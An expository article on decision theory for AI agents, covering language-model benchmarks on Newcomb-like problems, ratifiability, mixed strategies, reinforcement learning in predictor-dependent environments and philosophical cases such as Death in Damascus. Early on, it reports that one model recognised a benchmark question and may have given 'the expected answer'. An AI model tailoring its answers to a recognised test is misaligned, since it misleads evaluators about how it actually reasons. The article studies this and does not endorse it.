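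Tests suggest that recent language models lean away from causal decision theory. In 2024, Oesterheld and colleagues gave models questions about Newcomb-like problems, in which a choice is informative about what similar agents or predictors do. Some questions asked what a given theory recommends, and others asked what the model itself would choose. Models that understood the theories better also tended to choose the answer that evidential decision theory recommends. Anthropic reproduced this result in its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and found that both understanding of the theories and agreement with evidential theory rose when a model had more computing time to reason.

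The evidential label may not quite fit Mythos 5. In 102 of its transcripts, the model worked out what functional decision theory or a close relative would recommend. In 90 of them it concluded that this matched the evidential answer, and it always chose that answer. In the other 12 it concluded that functional theory agreed with causal theory, and it followed functional theory in 10. But the model may have been giving the answer it thought was expected. In one transcript it recognised the problem, named the paper it came from and worked out "the expected answer".

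The best models now understand these problems well enough that confusion about the theories is unlikely to make their decisions unstable. The current version of the test, DTBench, has 407 questions with correct answers and 130 about attitudes. Random guessing would score 40% on the 407, according to Epoch AI. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 answered 98% correctly.

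An informal test from early 2026, *every major llm is a 1 box smoking thirder*, found that seven leading models all took one box in Newcomb's problem. When the prize in the closed box fell from $1,000,000 to $1,001, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 switched to taking both. Evidential decision theory also recommends switching, because with a 99% accurate predictor, one-boxers would average about $991 and two-boxers about $1,010. The switch is therefore consistent with principled reasoning, although the post treats it as a sign that the models were not reasoning from principle. The test used only a few prompts per model, so it gives little idea of how stable the answers were.

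Kundu and colleagues gave nine models a prisoner's dilemma with a score from 0% to 100% for how similar the other player was. Six models went from never cooperating at 0% to always cooperating at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini always defected, and in its reasoning it tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate peaked at 70% when the similarity score was 80%, but it never cooperated when the score was 100%. These rates are averages over only ten samples per setting.

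The prisoner's dilemma cannot reveal decision instability, because defecting dominates and is therefore ratifiable. The study also included Chicken, in which each player does best by choosing the opposite of what the other chooses. Against a sufficiently similar opponent, neither pure option is ratifiable, so Chicken is the closest of these games to the server problem. In Chicken, the similarity score affected choices mostly when the score was low. The study measured final choices, not changes of mind, so it does not show whether the models wavered.

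*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* includes a transcript in which Kimi K2.6 wavers between two options. It plays one of two market vendors, both copies of the same model, who must each hold their price or slash it. Slashing earns one point more whatever the other vendor does. Kimi first argues for slashing and rejects holding, then argues that it should hold because identical copies will make the same choice. It questions this argument several times before finally holding. Slashing is ratifiable throughout because it always earns more, so the wavering is not decision instability, though it looks similar. Kimi is moving between causal and evidential arguments. An investigator who found similar reasoning in a log could test for this by telling the agent which argument to use.

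The same experiment suggests that training can change which kind of reasoning a model favours. The researchers rewarded each of Kimi's answers according to how it scored against others in the same group. In any mixed group, defectors scored above the average and cooperators below it, so training reinforced defection. Afterwards, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely as before to say that causal decision theory is correct. On the DTBench attitude questions, 24 answers moved from evidential to causal and 2 moved the other way. Such training might therefore make an agent more prone to instability when its copies compete for servers, though the researchers did not test this.

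No published study appears to have traced an agent's reversals to the lack of a ratifiable option. Existing tests use questionnaires and single-move games. A convincing case would need a log of the agent alternating between two options, measured payoffs and probabilities under which neither option is ratifiable, and reruns in which the alternation stops once the agent's choice is no longer evidence about the state.

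## Whether randomising or more training settles the agent

When neither server is ratifiable, the agent may still have a stable choice if it can use a mixed option, in which it sets the probabilities and a random draw selects the server. More training might also help, since the agent could learn a stable way of choosing that nobody has worked out for it.

### How a random draw restores stability

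In the server problem, A is worth 10 − 5p and B is worth 10p, where p is the probability that the others are on A. Suppose that if this agent picks A with probability x, the others are also on A with probability x, but their draw is independent of its own. At x = 2/3, both servers are then worth 6.67. An agent that has adopted this mix gains nothing by moving to either server, so the mix is ratifiable. It also earns more than always choosing A, which earns 5, or always choosing B, which earns 0.

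If the others match the agent's pick only 90% of the time, the agent should pick A with a slightly different probability, x. The others then pick A with probability 0.9x + 0.1(1 − x), which reaches the break-even value of 2/3 when x is about 0.71.

The draw leaves the agent indifferent between the servers, so it has no reason to switch or to stay. An agent that draws again at every step will switch on 2 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 44% of steps, and its log will look as bad as before. The agent should draw once, record the result and keep to it for the whole job.

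### Harper's proposal

Harper (1986), in *Mixed Strategies and Ratifiability in Causal Decision Theory*, turned this into a general rule that the agent should choose an option with the highest causal expected utility among the ratifiable options, including mixed ones. In his version of Death in Damascus, dying is worth −100 and surviving is worth 0. An even draw between the cities is worth −50 wherever Death goes. Harper assumes Death can foresee the probabilities but not the result of the draw.

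Mixed options also help answer the complaint that the only ratifiable option can be bad. Harper takes an example from Skyrms in which a predictor puts money under three shells. If it expects the chooser to take the first shell, it puts 10 cents there. If it expects the second, it puts $10 there and $100 under the third. If it expects the third, it puts $20 there and $200 under the second. The first shell is the only ratifiable fixed choice. But choosing the second shell with probability 2/3 and the third with probability 1/3 is also ratifiable, and has an expected value of about $73 if the predictor's expectations follow the same probabilities.

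The philosopher Reed Richter offered a harder case. Two partners expect to choose alike. They get 10 each if both take the first option, 100 each if they differ, and −1,000 each if both take the second. Richter thought the sensible choice was simply the first option. Harper recommends taking it with probability 0.92. If both partners do this, each gets 16.8 on average, with a 0.6% chance of the −1,000 outcome. If the numbers are utilities, they already reflect how bad that outcome is, but if they are money or server time, an operator could reasonably refuse the gamble.

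### When a draw does not help

A random draw is useless against a predictor that foresees its result. This can happen by accident in software, because programs compute "random" numbers from a starting number called the seed. Copies of an agent that share a seed make the same draw and choose the same server. The 2/3 mix then averages only 3.33, less than the 5 from always choosing A, so each copy needs its own seed.

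A penalty for randomising can also remove the stable choice. In *A Note on the Existence of Ratifiable Acts*, Halpern (2018) describes a game of rock-paper-scissors that penalises any random play and has no equilibrium, however small the penalty. A player who randomises could avoid the penalty by playing the best reply to the opponent's most likely move, but always making the same move loses to anyone who knows it.

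Halpern also describes a predictor that reacts to the randomising itself. It puts $1,000 in whichever of two boxes, red or blue, it expects the agent not to take, but if it expects the agent to choose at random, it puts the money in the red box. An agent that plans to randomise therefore prefers to take red outright. But an agent that plans to take either box outright prefers the other one, so no plan is ratifiable.

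Harper regards cases with no ratifiable option as "genuinely pathological" and accepts that his theory gives no advice in them. Halpern considers a penalty for randomising quite ordinary, because randomising takes people mental effort. A program needs almost no computation to generate a random number, but a company rule that penalises irreproducible runs would have the same effect.

### Getting a language model to draw

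Some language models fail to carry out a mixed option, even though they already pick their words at random. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) told six models to choose one letter with a stated probability and another letter otherwise. When the probabilities were unequal and the models reasoned without a tool, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash always chose the more likely letter, and GPT-6 Luna chose the less likely one in 6 of 960 replies. Such a model, told to pick server A two-thirds of the time, would therefore pick it almost every time, which would bring back the original instability.

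When told to mix the letters equally and shown their earlier picks, five of the six models had a different fault: they switched too often. They changed letters on 80–99% of consecutive decisions, whereas independent draws would change on 50%. All 48 of Gemma 4's ten-pick sequences contained exactly five of each letter. An agent that switches at almost every step may therefore be trying to look random. An investigator should check whether its instructions or reasoning mention mixing before concluding that the decision has no stable answer.

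A random-number tool cut the average error from 15–19 percentage points to 3 or less. But the models did not always use it when they had to choose their own strategy. Foster also had them play matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. When one prize was larger than the rest, Gemma 4 called the tool in only 7% of decisions. In a separate test without the tool, several models calculated the right mix, but their reasoning then favoured a single action. *Failure to Mix* (2025) also found that models could work out a mixed strategy but fail to carry it out. An operator who knows the right probabilities should have the program make the draw and give the model only the result.

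### Environments that respond to the policy

Calculating how to mix actions requires knowing their payoffs. When the payoffs are unknown, an agent might find a stable policy through reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions and repeats those that earn more reward. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies what such agents learn when others respond to how the agents generally choose.

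In the standard model of reinforcement learning, the reward and the next state depend on the current state and the action. In what Bell and colleagues call a Newcomblike decision process, both can also depend on the agent's policy, which is the probability of each action in each state. In their example, a self-driving car decides at random each morning whether to drive carefully, and careful driving may do better in this trial. But once other drivers know that such cars are always careful, they may cut in front of them, making careful driving slower than it was in the trial.

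The agents in the study learn a value Q for each action. In a problem with a single state, they update it after every attempt:

new Q(action) = (1 − α) × old Q(action) + α × reward

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, controls how much the latest reward counts. An epsilon-greedy agent takes the action with the highest Q, but tries another with a small probability epsilon. A softmax agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/temperature), so a lower temperature favours the action with the highest Q more strongly. Both agents normally explore less over time.

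A policy is strongly ratifiable if every action it takes is among the best available, given that the agent follows that policy. It is weakly ratifiable if the actions it takes are equally good, even if an action it never takes would be better. Any policy that always takes the same action is therefore weakly ratifiable.

Bell and colleagues prove that if an agent of this kind settles on a policy, that policy is strongly ratifiable. The proof assumes that the agent eventually favours the actions with the highest learned values and that those values become accurate. In the server problem, for example, the agent could not settle on A. It would learn that A is worth 5, but it would get 10 whenever it tried B while the others stayed on A, so B's learned value would overtake A's and the agent would move away from A. If the agent stops trying some actions altogether, it may never discover that one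 of them is better, and the theorem guarantees only weak ratifiability.

### Why a ratifiable policy exists

A strongly ratifiable policy always exists if rewards and transitions change continuously with the policy. With two servers, for example, the advantage of A over B is 10 − 15x, where x is the probability that the agent chooses A. The advantage falls continuously from 10 when the agent never chooses A to −5 when it always does, so it must reach zero in between, at x = 2/3. At that probability, the agent has no reason to change its policy.

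With more actions, the proof uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. If payoffs change continuously with the policy, the theorem guarantees that at least one policy is among the best for the environment it produces. Halpern proves a similar result for single choices, provided that randomising does not itself lower the payoff and that the evidence it provides is the weighted average of the evidence each possible action provides. The predictor that reacts to randomising violates the second condition.

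There may be no ratifiable policy if the payoffs jump as the agent's probability of choosing A changes. Suppose a scheduler sends everyone else to A once that probability reaches 0.5, and to B otherwise. At 0.5, the advantage of A falls from 10 to −5 without passing through zero. The agent should always choose A if the probability is below 0.5 and always choose B otherwise, so it has reason to change whichever policy it adopts.

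*Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) shows that an agent can still be stable on average if it draws a new policy for each run. Against this scheduler, it could choose A with probability 0.5 in two-thirds of runs and 0.49 in the rest. A and B would then both average 6.67 across runs, so the agent could gain almost nothing by switching to any fixed policy. For tasks with several steps, Mandal guarantees only that small changes to the policy would not help, and gives an example in which some larger change always would. In both cases, the agent's policy still changes from run to run.

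### Learners that never settle

A learner may not reach a ratifiable policy even when one exists. In Death in Damascus, the only strongly ratifiable policy is to choose each city with equal probability. An epsilon-greedy agent puts nearly all its probability on one city, so Bell and colleagues conclude that it cannot converge if it keeps exploring.

Such an agent might still spend a steady share of its time in each city. For single-state problems, Bell and colleagues prove that if several actions each keep a lasting share of the agent's choices, those actions must earn the same when the agent plays each of them exclusively. Both cities in Death in Damascus meet this condition, since Death finds an agent that always goes to the same one. But an agent that splits its days equally by alternating between the cities does much worse than one that picks at random. If Death foresees the current policy,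 picking at random with equal odds earns 5 on average, while an agent that is nearly certain to be in one city at any given time earns close to 0.

In the server problem, always choosing A earns 5 and always choosing B earns 0, so A and B can't both keep a lasting share. If the shares settle and exploration is spread normally over time, the theorems imply that A's share approaches 100% and switches to B become ever rarer.

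A softmax agent can approach a real mix. It chooses A with probability 2/3 when A's learned value exceeds B's by 0.69 times the temperature, so the required gap shrinks as the temperature falls. Bell and colleagues simulated an asymmetric Death in Damascus with the same payoffs as the servers. They set the temperature at step n to n^−k and ran at least 20,000 runs for each value of k, counting how many had reached the 2/3 mix after 5,000 steps. The agent reached it reliably when cooling was slow (a small k), and the curve of success rate against k bent sharply at k = 0.5. One possible explanation is that the random error in an average shrinks as n^−0.5, so under faster cooling the error can exceed the gap that the mix requires.

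Slow cooling doesn't help in the Repellor Problem, which Bell and colleagues built to defeat softmax agents. The problem has three actions, and the only strongly ratifiable policy is an even mix. Near that mix, each percentage point added to an action's probability raises its reward by about 0.05. When an action becomes slightly more likely, its reward rises, which makes it more likely still, and the agent moves away from the even mix. By the theorem, the policy almost surely never converges if the agent explores forever and uses the same learning rate for every action.

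The evidence for a simpler game, loss-averse rock-paper-scissors, comes from simulation. A win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10, and the opponent chooses with the same probabilities as the agent. When the agent mostly plays rock, so does the opponent, so paper does best and the agent moves to it. For the same reason, it then moves to scissors and back to rock. In five runs of an epsilon-greedy agent with epsilon at 0.01, the share of past rounds spent on rock rose and fell in ever longer swings, probably because each reversal had to outweigh a longer history. A softmax agent also failed to settle in five runs. Bell and colleagues conjecture that slow-cooling softmax agents never converge in this game and that epsilon-greedy agents never reach steady shares of the three moves, but they have proved neither.

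### Settling on a worse policy

Even when training settles an agent, the resulting policy may be poor. In Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, the closed box holds 10 if the predictor expects one-boxing, and the open box always holds 5. If the agent takes one box with probability x, one-boxing is worth 10x and two-boxing is worth 5 + 10x. Two-boxing is always worth 5 more, so it is the only strongly ratifiable policy. But the agent's expected payoff is 5 + 5x, which is highest when it always takes one box.

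| Problem | Strongly ratifiable policy | What it earns | Best policy | What it earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Always two boxes | 5 | Always one box | 10 |
| Death in Damascus | Even draw | 5 | Even draw | 5 |
| Two servers | A with probability 2/3 | 6.67 | The same | 6.67 |
| Loss-averse rock-paper-scissors | Even draw | −3 | Any one move, always | 0 |

In loss-averse rock-paper-scissors, the only strongly ratifiable policy is the even mix, which is also the worst possible policy because it produces the most losses. Always playing rock against an opponent who always plays rock produces only draws. An epsilon-greedy agent that keeps changing its favourite move earns about −0.09 a round between changes, compared with the −3 it would earn by settling.

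Harper's rule has the same weakness. In Schwarz's problem with the black and white boxes, choosing black with a probability of about one in a thousand is ratifiable and worth about $999, if the predictor's expectations follow the same probabilities. Choosing each box with equal probability would be worth about $250,000, but it is not ratifiable, because a chooser who adopts it would rather take the white box with certainty.

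### How far this applies to language models

Bell and colleagues leave policy-gradient methods, which train most language models, to future work. These methods raise the probability of actions that did better than expected and do not need to learn a value for each action. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) compares the two main ones. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains a second network to predict rewards. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples several answers to one prompt and compares each reward with the group's average. Most open-source developers have dropped the second network.

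The theorems about learned action values therefore do not apply directly, but the policies where training can settle are similar. Mandal proves that a policy is locally stable exactly when the policy gradient, calculated as if the environment were fixed, offers no improvement. When the agent makes only one choice, local stability amounts to strong ratifiability. In Newcomb's problem, for example, the closed box is the same for every answer in a group, so two-boxing answers score 5 more than one-boxing answers and training reinforces two-boxing. The Kimi vendors learned to slash their prices in much the same way.

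GRPO also has a counterpart to weak ratifiability. It makes no update when every answer in a group earns the same reward. A model that already takes one box every time may therefore keep doing so, because no two-boxing answer appears for comparison.

Whether policy-gradient training reaches a ratifiable mix depends on the problem. With the two servers, A is better when x is below 2/3 and worse when x is above 2/3, so small updates move x towards that value from either side. In the Repellor Problem, the same reasoning suggests that updates move away from the even mix.

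More training may also fail to settle agents that learn against one another. *GARIP* (2026) recalls the classical result that when two opponents each follow their own gradient in a zero-sum game, their policies circle the equilibrium, so the average over time converges but the latest policy does not. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) notes the same failure in a large family of standard learning rules. The gap also affects language models. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) trains them on preferences through self-play, and its convergence guarantee covers the average of all the policies from training, while developers usually deploy the last one.

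This kind of instability appears between versions of a model. A deployed agent with fixed weights does not update its policy during a run, so a learning cycle cannot explain ten reversals in one log. An investigator can look for such a cycle by giving the same choice to versions saved at different points in training. If they favour server A, then B, then A again, stopping at a different point would change which server the agent prefers without making the training stable. These cycles do not arise when a model trains on a fixed set of coding problems with fixed tests, because the problems and tests do not change in response to its policy.

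### Training on the value of whole policies

A learner can avoid settling on two-boxing if it compares whole policies instead of actions. In Bell and colleagues' Newcomb problem, taking one box half the time earns 7.5, and taking one box 60% of the time earns 8. A learner that tried both policies, and let the predictor respond to each, would move towards one-boxing.

Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, develop a method of this kind. It changes the policy slightly, measures the payoff after the environment has responded, and uses the difference to choose the next change. They prove that it finds a nearly optimal policy if the environment responds smoothly and a bonus for keeping choices random is large enough relative to that response. For an operator, the main drawback is that every comparison requires deploying another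 policy and waiting for others to react.

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) also score whole policies. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of choice for agents that cannot assign a probability to every possibility. Where probabilities are missing, the agent assumes the worst case and picks the policy that does best under it. The program keeps a list of candidate policies, including randomised ones, and calculates the worst-case value of each.

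In Aryal and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, the open box holds $1 and the closed box holds $10 or nothing. With a predictor of accuracy p, one-boxing earns 10p on average and two-boxing earns 11 − 10p, so one-boxing is better when p exceeds 0.55. The agent switched to one-boxing at that point and earned the best possible average. They also report optimal choices in the asymmetric Death in Damascus, which needs a random draw. But the agent was given the full payoffs and the predictor's accuracy at the start. It had nothing to learn, and the worst-case rule had no unknown to act on, so the agent's success came from scoring policies instead of actions.

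The worst-case rule made a difference in other tests, where others did not respond to the agent's policy. In one, the option with the higher reward could be a trap that occasionally lost the agent 1,000. When 99% of the simulated worlds contained a trap, an ordinary Bayesian agent that started out believing only 1% did had a catastrophe rate of 65%, compared with 4% for both the infra-Bayesian agent and a Bayesian agent with the right starting belief. When only 1% of worlds contained a trap, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution led to a median shortfall from the best policy of 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a well-informed Bayesian agent.

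All these problems have a single state and a handful of outcomes, and the method has not yet been extended to tasks with many steps. An operator choosing between a few policies can use the same idea without the theory by running each policy long enough for the other agents to adjust, then comparing the total results.

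## Choosing when every option will be regretted

A random draw can settle an unstable decision only if the agent can make one and nobody foresees the result. Otherwise, the agent may have to choose an option it already expects to regret. Philosophers disagree about whether this can be rational and, if so, which option the agent should choose.

### The psychopath button

Much of the dispute goes back to a case in Egan's *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory* (2005). Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without them, but he would much rather live among them than die, and he is fairly sure that only a psychopath would press. Pressing would be evidence that he is already a psychopath, but it would not make him one.

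Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, gives the case these payoffs:

| Paul's option | Paul is a psychopath | Paul is not a psychopath |
|---|---|---|
| Press | −100 | 10 |
| Don't press | 0 | 0 |

Paul puts the probability that he is a psychopath at 95% if he presses and 5% if he doesn't. While he expects not to press, pressing is worth 0.05 × (−100) + 0.95 × 10 = 4.5, which is better than the 0 he gets from not pressing. Once he has decided to press, pressing is worth 0.95 × (−100) + 0.05 × 10 = −94.5. Neither option is ratifiable, but he would regret pressing by 94.5 and not pressing by only 4.5.

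Egan thinks pressing is plainly irrational, but he argues that causal decision theory endorses it because the theory evaluates the options using Paul's initial belief that he is probably not a psychopath. He concludes that the theory is wrong, though he has no replacement for it. Ahmed (2010) replies in *Smokers and psychos* that if Newcomb's problem does not refute causal decision theory, Egan's cases don't either.

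### Whether expected regret rules out a choice

Arntzenius (2007) holds in *No Regrets* that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting a decision. He calls this Piaf's maxim, after the singer of "Non, je ne regrette rien". He argues for it partly by analogy. If a friend who shares all your opinions and tastes learns something more, and can only tell you what to do, you should follow the advice. A future self who differs from you only in having more evidence is in the same position, so you should already want what you expect her to want.

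The analogy gives Paul little help, because his future self would advise the opposite of whatever he had decided, whether that was to press or not. Plommer points out that Arntzenius uses regret in two separate ways. Causal decision theory passes the test based on the better-informed friend, but Arntzenius still objects to it in unstable decisions because the chooser will want to revoke whatever she picks.

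Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, distinguishes two rules that someone might build on the maxim:

- **No Regrets (strong):** if you know that you will regret an option once you choose it, you cannot rationally choose it.
- **No Regrets (weak):** if you know that you will regret an option once you choose it, and there is an alternative you would not regret choosing, you cannot rationally choose it.

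Joyce rejects the strong rule because it forbids Paul both to press and not to press, although he has to do one or the other. Plommer makes the same point using the principle that "ought" implies "can". The weak rule forbids neither option, since Paul has no alternative that he wouldn't regret.

The weak rule faces the earlier complaint that the only ratifiable option can be a bad one. In *Decision problems without equilibria*, Schwarz imagines a traveller who can go to Aleppo, Damascus or Homs. The god Dionysos has predicted the traveller's choice, very probably correctly. If he predicted Aleppo or Damascus, he is waiting in that city to give the traveller a mildly unpleasant evening. If he predicted Homs, he will gas everyone in the other two cities. A different god will torture the traveller in Homs, whatever Dionysos predicted.

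| Traveller's option | Predicted Aleppo | Predicted Damascus | Predicted Homs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleppo | −1 | 0 | −25 |
| Damascus | 0 | −1 | −25 |
| Homs | −10 | −10 | −20 |

Homs is the only city that the traveller would not regret choosing, so the weak rule sends him there. If the prediction is right, he has no regrets, but he is 19 units worse off than if he had gone to Aleppo and regretted it by one unit. Schwarz is unsure whether to accept this result or to let the traveller choose an unratifiable city. The rule looks like a poor guide to building an agent here, because it avoids a small regret by accepting a much worse outcome.

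### Deliberation as repeated updating

Joyce denies that causal decision theory requires Paul to press. Under the theory, Paul should evaluate his options using his current beliefs, but he should not act on that evaluation until he has taken in all the free evidence about what his options would cause, including the evidence of his own leanings. When Paul finds that pressing looks better, he learns that he is more likely to press, and so more likely to be a psychopath. His starting beliefs also conflict, because he rates pressing higher but is nearly certain that he won't press, and so expects himself to act irrationally.

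To remove the conflict, Joyce uses a model of deliberation that Skyrms developed and Arntzenius also adopts. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, describes it as a feedback loop that runs from acts to states of the world, from there to expected utilities, and back to acts. Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, breaks it into four steps:

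1. Calculate the expected utility of every option from current beliefs.
2. Raise the probability of taking the option that looks best, and lower the others.
3. Revise the probabilities of the states to match.
4. Repeat until nothing changes.

The process ends at a deliberational equilibrium, where all the options that the chooser might still take have equal value. Otherwise, step 2 would change their probabilities again. If Paul's probability of pressing is x, his probability of being a psychopath is 0.05 + 0.9x, and pressing is worth 4.5 − 99x. This equals 0, the value of not pressing, when x = 1/22, so Paul ends up about 95% sure that he won't press.

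Joyce uses Egan's brain lesion case to show that the result can depend on how the chooser carries out step 3. In his version, 30% of people have the lesion and would miss if they shot. The other 70% never miss. Of the people with the lesion, 70% shoot, compared with 10% of those without it. Hitting the target is worth 10, missing is worth −10 and not shooting is worth 0, so the options are equal when the probability of having the lesion is 50%. If the chooser holds fixed what shooting would reveal about the lesion, the options become equal when her probability of shooting is 60%. If she instead holds fixed how often people with and without the lesion shoot, they become equal at 40%. Joyce prefers the second calculation but admits that he has no decisive argument for it. Anyone who uses the model to say which way an agent should lean therefore has to decide which beliefs stay fixed while the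 agent deliberates.

### How large each revision can be

Even when an equilibrium exists, an agent that revises its leaning too sharply will not reach it. Take the two servers again, and suppose that the other copies always choose as this agent does. If p is the agent's probability of choosing A, it is also the probability that the others are on A. As before, A is then better than B by 10 − 15p. A simple way to carry out step 2 is to move p in proportion to that advantage:

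new p = p + k(10 − 15p)

The constant k sets the size of each revision, and p stops at 0 or 1 if the formula would take it further. Starting from p = 0.5:

| Revision | k = 0.1 | k = 2/15 | k = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.833 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.625 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.6875 | 0.833 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.656 | 0.5 | 0 |

With k = 0.1, the agent overshoots by less each time and settles at 2/3. With k = 2/15, it alternates between 0.5 and 0.833 forever. With k = 0.2, it swings between certainty of A and certainty of B. Each revision multiplies the distance from 2/3 by 1 − 15k, so the swings shrink only if k is below 2/15. Below 1/15, the agent approaches 2/3 without overshooting.

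The limit on k depends on how strongly the agent's leaning changes the value of its options. Doubling every payoff would halve the largest safe value of k. If the other copies matched this agent only 90% of the time, A's advantage would be 8.5 − 12p, and endless alternation would begin at k = 1/6 instead. Joyce takes from Skyrms a rule that doesn't require choosing k by hand. It multiplies each option's probability by the option's value, then divides by the average value of all the options, weighted by their current probabilities. With the servers, p rises from 0.5 to 0.6, 0.636 and 0.652, and approaches 2/3.

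These numbers can't be applied directly to a transcript, because a language model does not store p or apply a fixed k. Huttegger also notes that real deliberation uses resources, which the mathematical model leaves out. Still, switching may come from the size of the revisions. An agent that treats every new consideration as decisive behaves as in the last column of the table. Asking it to state a probability and move it only part of the way each time might reduce the switching, and an operator can test this with little effort on a saved state.

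### What to do at equilibrium

An agent that has settled at 2/3 still has to use one of the servers. According to Joyce, it may pick either, or choose at random with any odds, because both are worth the same given everything it knows. He compares this to picking between things one likes equally. The 2/3 measures how strongly the agent's motives favour A, and gives it no further reason to choose A. Arntzenius thinks decision theory determines how confident an agent should be that it will take each option, but not which act is rational.

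Ahmed objects that it would be odd for Paul to be confident that he won't press if he is indifferent between pressing and not pressing. Schwarz, in *CDT for reflective agents (EDC, ch.3)*, answers that a donkey between two equally good stacks of hay can resolve to eat from one, and then be confident about what it will do while still liking both equally. But the donkey can carry out its resolution without changing its mind, whereas if Paul resolves to press, he learns something that makes pressing look terrible. Schwarz also suggests that in an unstable decision some process below conscious reasoning selects the act, so Paul controls only the odds of each act.

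The philosopher Dmitri Gallow, in a comment on Schwarz's post, attributes a simpler rule to Armendt. At any moment before, during or after deliberation, an option is permissible if it then has the highest causal expected utility. The rule forbids Paul to press while he is confident that he will, and requires him to press while he is confident that he won't. At equilibrium it allows him to do either, as Joyce's rule does. The difference between the two rules matters when an agent has to choose before deliberation has settled.

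Plommer accepts most of Joyce's account but objects to letting Paul decide by a random draw. If Paul presses with probability 1/22 and pressing remains evidence that he is a psychopath, there is a 19/440 chance that he presses and dies, and a 1/440 chance that he presses and survives. The draw is worth about −4.3, while pressing and not pressing are both worth 0 at those beliefs. Paul would therefore regret choosing the draw too. A defender of the draw could reply that the result of a die roll is not evidence about Paul's mental health. Plommer answers that pressing would then no longer be evidence about whether Paul is a psychopath, which contradicts the description of the case. The same problem arises with the servers when the copies share a seed.

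An agent may also find it hard to carry out a choice it regrets. As Paul's hand moves towards the button, his probability of pressing it rises above 1/22, and he wants to pull back. Plommer sees two ways out and is comfortable with neither. Paul could somehow keep his equilibrium beliefs until it is too late to stop, or he could go through with a choice he now sees as worse. The first is easier in software. The controlling program can draw a server and submit the job in one operation, so the model has no turn between the two steps in which to reverse the choice.

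### Paying for an unpredictable coin

A case from Ahmed more strongly challenges the idea that any pick will do. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017) assigns dollar values to it. Suppose Tereza values survival at $1,000 and can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo for free. Death has predicted perfectly where she will go. For $1, she can buy a coin and let it decide. Death may have foreseen the purchase, but he could predict the coin's result no better than chance.

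If q is her probability that Death is in Aleppo, staying is worth $1,000q and fleeing is worth $1,000(1 − q), so at least one of them is always worth $500 or more. Buying the coin for $1 gives her an even chance of survival wherever Death is, so it is worth $499. Under Joyce's and Arntzenius's versions of causal decision theory, she should therefore keep her dollar. Yet she will certainly die if she refuses the coin, and she has a 50% chance of living if she buys it.

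Solomon replies that Tereza should be indifferent even to a free coin. At equilibrium, she gives herself a 50% chance of surviving in Aleppo. Either Death is there and she will certainly die, or he is not and she will certainly live. Tossing the coin replaces either certainty with an even chance, which helps her if Death is in Aleppo and hurts her if he is not.

This reply fairly describes what the causal calculation measures, but it does not answer the complaint. Tereza knows that if she picks a city without the coin, Death will be there, so the case in which the coin hurts her never arises. The reply works only if she ignores what her choice reveals about where Death will be, and Ahmed's case is meant to show that she shouldn't. For an agent facing a real predictor, unpredictable randomness is worth paying for, and the agent's designer should not trust a calculation that gives that randomness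 no value.

Soares and Levinstein concede that some other version of causal decision theory might buy the coin, so they add a case that no standard version can escape. Tereza can also pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. If she dies there, she speaks with the gods, which is worth $1,501 to her, so she nets $500. If she climbs and Death is elsewhere, she ends up $1 down. Wherever Death is, she would do better in either city than on the mountain, so causal decision theory rules out climbing. She dies in a city with nothing, while a climber whom Death predicts correctly ends up with $500.

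### Judging the whole policy, or the news

Soares and Levinstein propose functional decision theory as a remedy. Under it, Tereza chooses as if her choice also set Death's prediction, so she buys the coin and climbs the mountain. In the psychopath button case, they assume that whether someone is a psychopath depends partly on how they would act, so Paul can reason that if he pressed the button, he would be a psychopath. He therefore doesn't press it, and he has no reason to reconsider.

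That verdict depends on the assumption about psychopathy. If psychopathy were a brain condition that only made pressing more likely, they would have to model the case differently. They also acknowledge a gap in the theory. It relies on what would be true if a fixed procedure produced a different output, and on how similar two procedures must be to count as the same, and nobody has a complete account of either.

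Evidential decision theory needs no such account because the instability doesn't arise. It evaluates each option assuming the chooser takes it, so pressing is worth −94.5 and not pressing is worth 0, whichever way Paul is leaning.

Evidential decision theory can give bad advice when an option is evidence of a good outcome but does nothing to bring it about. Soares and Levinstein give the example of a blackmail letter. A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor who knows whether the rumour is true sends her a letter asking for $1,000. He sends it only if there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she won't. Once she has the letter, paying is evidence that she will lose only the $1,000, while refusing is evidence that she will lose $1,000,000. Evidential decision theory therefore recommends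 paying, although the payment does nothing about the termites. Functional decision theory recommends refusing, because her decision procedure affects when she gets the letter but not whether the house has termites. The tests described earlier found that leading language models tend to give evidential answers, so operators have reason to check how their agents respond to messages built this way.

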